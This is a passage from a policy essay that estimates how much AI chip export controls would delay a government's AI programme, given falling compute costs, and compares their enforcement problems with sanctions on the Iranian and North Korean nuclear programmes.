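The last difference is how much a government needs. North Korea needed enough material for a few bombs, and its rivals' larger arsenals did not make those bombs useless. A government that wants AI for economic or military competition needs compute on a scale comparable with its rivals', so even a partial shortage hurts it. This is a good reason to expect more from chip controls than from sanctions on a bomb programme, but it applies only to competition between countries. If an agreement is meant to keep everyone below some dangerous level of capability, a government could again break it with a certain amount, however much its rivals have. Preventing this is harder than with uranium, because the compute needed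 to reach that level falls every year.

### An illustrative estimate of the delay

A simple formula shows how much the falling cost matters. Suppose a capability costs $C$ today, its cost halves every $T$ years, and a developer can spend $B$. The developer gets there when the cost has fallen to $B$, which takes

$$t = T \log_2\frac{C}{B}$$

years. Now suppose that controls multiply the cost by $k$ and the developer responds by multiplying its budget by $b$. The wait becomes $T\log_2\frac{kC}{bB}$, so the controls cause a delay of

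$$T \log_2\frac{k}{b}$$

If controls quadruple the cost, the cost halves every year, and the budget stays the same, the delay is $1 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ years. If the developer also quadruples its budget, the delay is zero.

One year is probably too long for $T$. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, with halving times of 8, 7½ and 6 months, though one of these, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models rather than training them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a similar rate, about 3.5 times a year, from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines algorithmic gains of about 3 times a year with hardware that gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year. Together these make a given capability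 about 3.9 times cheaper each year, a halving time of six months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. The figure depends partly on subjective weights, but a country under chip controls is usually trying to catch up, so the ordinary estimates may understate how fast the compute it needs is falling.

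| Halving time | Cost ×4, same budget | Cost ×4, budget ×2 | Cost ×100, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (illustration) | 24 months | 12 months | 80 months |
| 7½ months | 15 months | 7½ months | 50 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 40 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months | 13 months |

Making chips much more expensive causes surprisingly little delay, because each doubling of the cost adds only the time it takes for the cost to halve again. If the cost halves every six months, controls would have to raise it about a millionfold to cause a ten-year delay. A halt lasting decades therefore can't depend on expensive chips alone.

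The formula also suggests that financial and compute controls have different weaknesses. A nuclear programme would have a long $T$, because uranium does not become twice as effective every six months, so a lasting fourfold increase in its costs could delay it for many years if the government refused to pay more. But Iran and North Korea could protect their programmes' budgets fairly cheaply, and probably raise them. Quadrupling the budget of a hypothetical $1 billion programme takes another $3 billion a year, while quadrupling a $50 billion compute budget takes another $150 billion, which few governments could find. An AI developer will therefore have more trouble paying to get round the controls, but may only have to wait for the same computing power to become more effective.

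Waiting doesn't help a country match its rivals, since they keep advancing too, but shared research shortens the lag. The earlier estimate of 23 months, for a country with a fourteenth of the leader's compute, left out improvements in software. If published research also triples everyone's efficiency each year, the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year instead of fourfold, and the lag falls to $\ln 14/\ln 12 \approx 1.1$ years, or about 13 months.

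### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is that controls may change $T$. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gains it examines, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both depends on scale, so a country short of chips may gain less from the same published ideas.

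Slowing the fall in costs could matter more than raising the price. Suppose a capability costs 16 times what a developer can afford, and its cost halves every six months. Without controls, the developer can afford it in two years. If controls quadruple the cost, it takes three years. If the shortage of computing power also slows the halving to once a year, it takes six years, and the delay caused by controls grows from one year to four.

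The MIRI draft tries to lengthen $T$. *Article VIII*, an online version of the draft's research rules from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict work on more efficient training methods, training across scattered computers and better AI chips. Governments have little experience with such restrictions. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, to cover "intrusion software". Scher and colleagues argue that restricting AI research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work. That argument is weaker if AI systems can do the work too.

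The formula also assumes that a developer can always buy chips at some price. If suppliers refuse to sell, a larger budget doesn't help, and the delay lasts until the developer finds another source or needs fewer chips. But $k$ may shrink as smugglers gain experience, which North Korea's buyers seem to have done. It may also start close to 1 for a country with a large stockpile.

Progress is less smooth than a constant halving time implies. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would more than cancel a fourfold increase in cost, and it might come with little warning.

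### Should compute controls do better than financial ones?

The best reason to think chip controls could work better than financial measures is that they directly restrict equipment a programme needs. Financial pressure seems to have lost most of its effect before it reached the weapons programmes, partly because a government can protect a weapons budget when national income falls. It can't use the same method to replace chips it is unable to buy. Chip controls are therefore more like the restrictions on procurement that probably held back Iran's advanced centrifuges than like the banking measures of 2012. They still work only if having fewer chips slows progress, and much of the effect of the American controls seems to be lost at that step.

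Compute controls could also be better for bargaining than financial measures. Halting enrichment would not have got Iran off FATF's black list. Under the AI proposals, a country would get chips or market access for keeping the AI rules themselves, so it would know what it had to do. Scher and colleagues count the right to own and make chips under supervision as a reason to join. But a government must also believe that the reward will last. Because the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, a government might doubt this and prefer to build its own chip industry.

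The comparison has a serious problem, because FATF's countermeasures apply to two countries with few powerful friends, whereas an AI agreement has to restrain the United States and China. No coalition could cut the United States off from American chips. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, and that the great powers' interests in AI diverge more. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto over the body that runs the agreement, so either could paralyse it, much as Russia used its Security Council veto to end the UN panel on North Korea.

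Supporters can reply that the two leading countries would each keep the rules because the other did, with inspections to confirm it, and would use chip denial only against other countries. This makes enforcement more plausible, since most other countries depend on chips from the two leaders' suppliers or allies. A credible threat might also deter some governments from starting a forbidden project, as Miller argues about nuclear weapons. But enforcement would then depend on an agreement between the two leaders, which chip controls cannot produce by themselves.

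Such an agreement would also leave most of the chips in place. A government that withdrew could take over its own data centres and start training at once, much as Iran could go back to the centrifuges it had stored under the 2015 deal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and say that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose not to require this because people would lose the use of today's AI. They rely instead on strong inspections and a readiness to act quickly, which would have to work better than they have in Iran.

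Enforcement is even harder once a model has been trained. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, and that the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. An agreement made after someone has trained a dangerous model would therefore have to monitor groups of chips far too small for satellites to find.

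Barnett proposes acting before such a model exists. He rates hidden hardware as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the spread of dangerous models as almost impossible. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it also means the proposals become outdated quickly. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. If compute requirements have since fallen threefold a year, the usual estimate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit in late 2026 could match one that needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations a year earlier. At MIRI's catch-up rate, it could match one that needed 6 × 10²⁵. Governments took six years to move from the first UN sanctions on Iran to the oil embargo and the SWIFT cut-off, and those measures hurt its economy despite the delay. If an AI agreement tightened that slowly, its chip limits might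 no longer restrict anything important.
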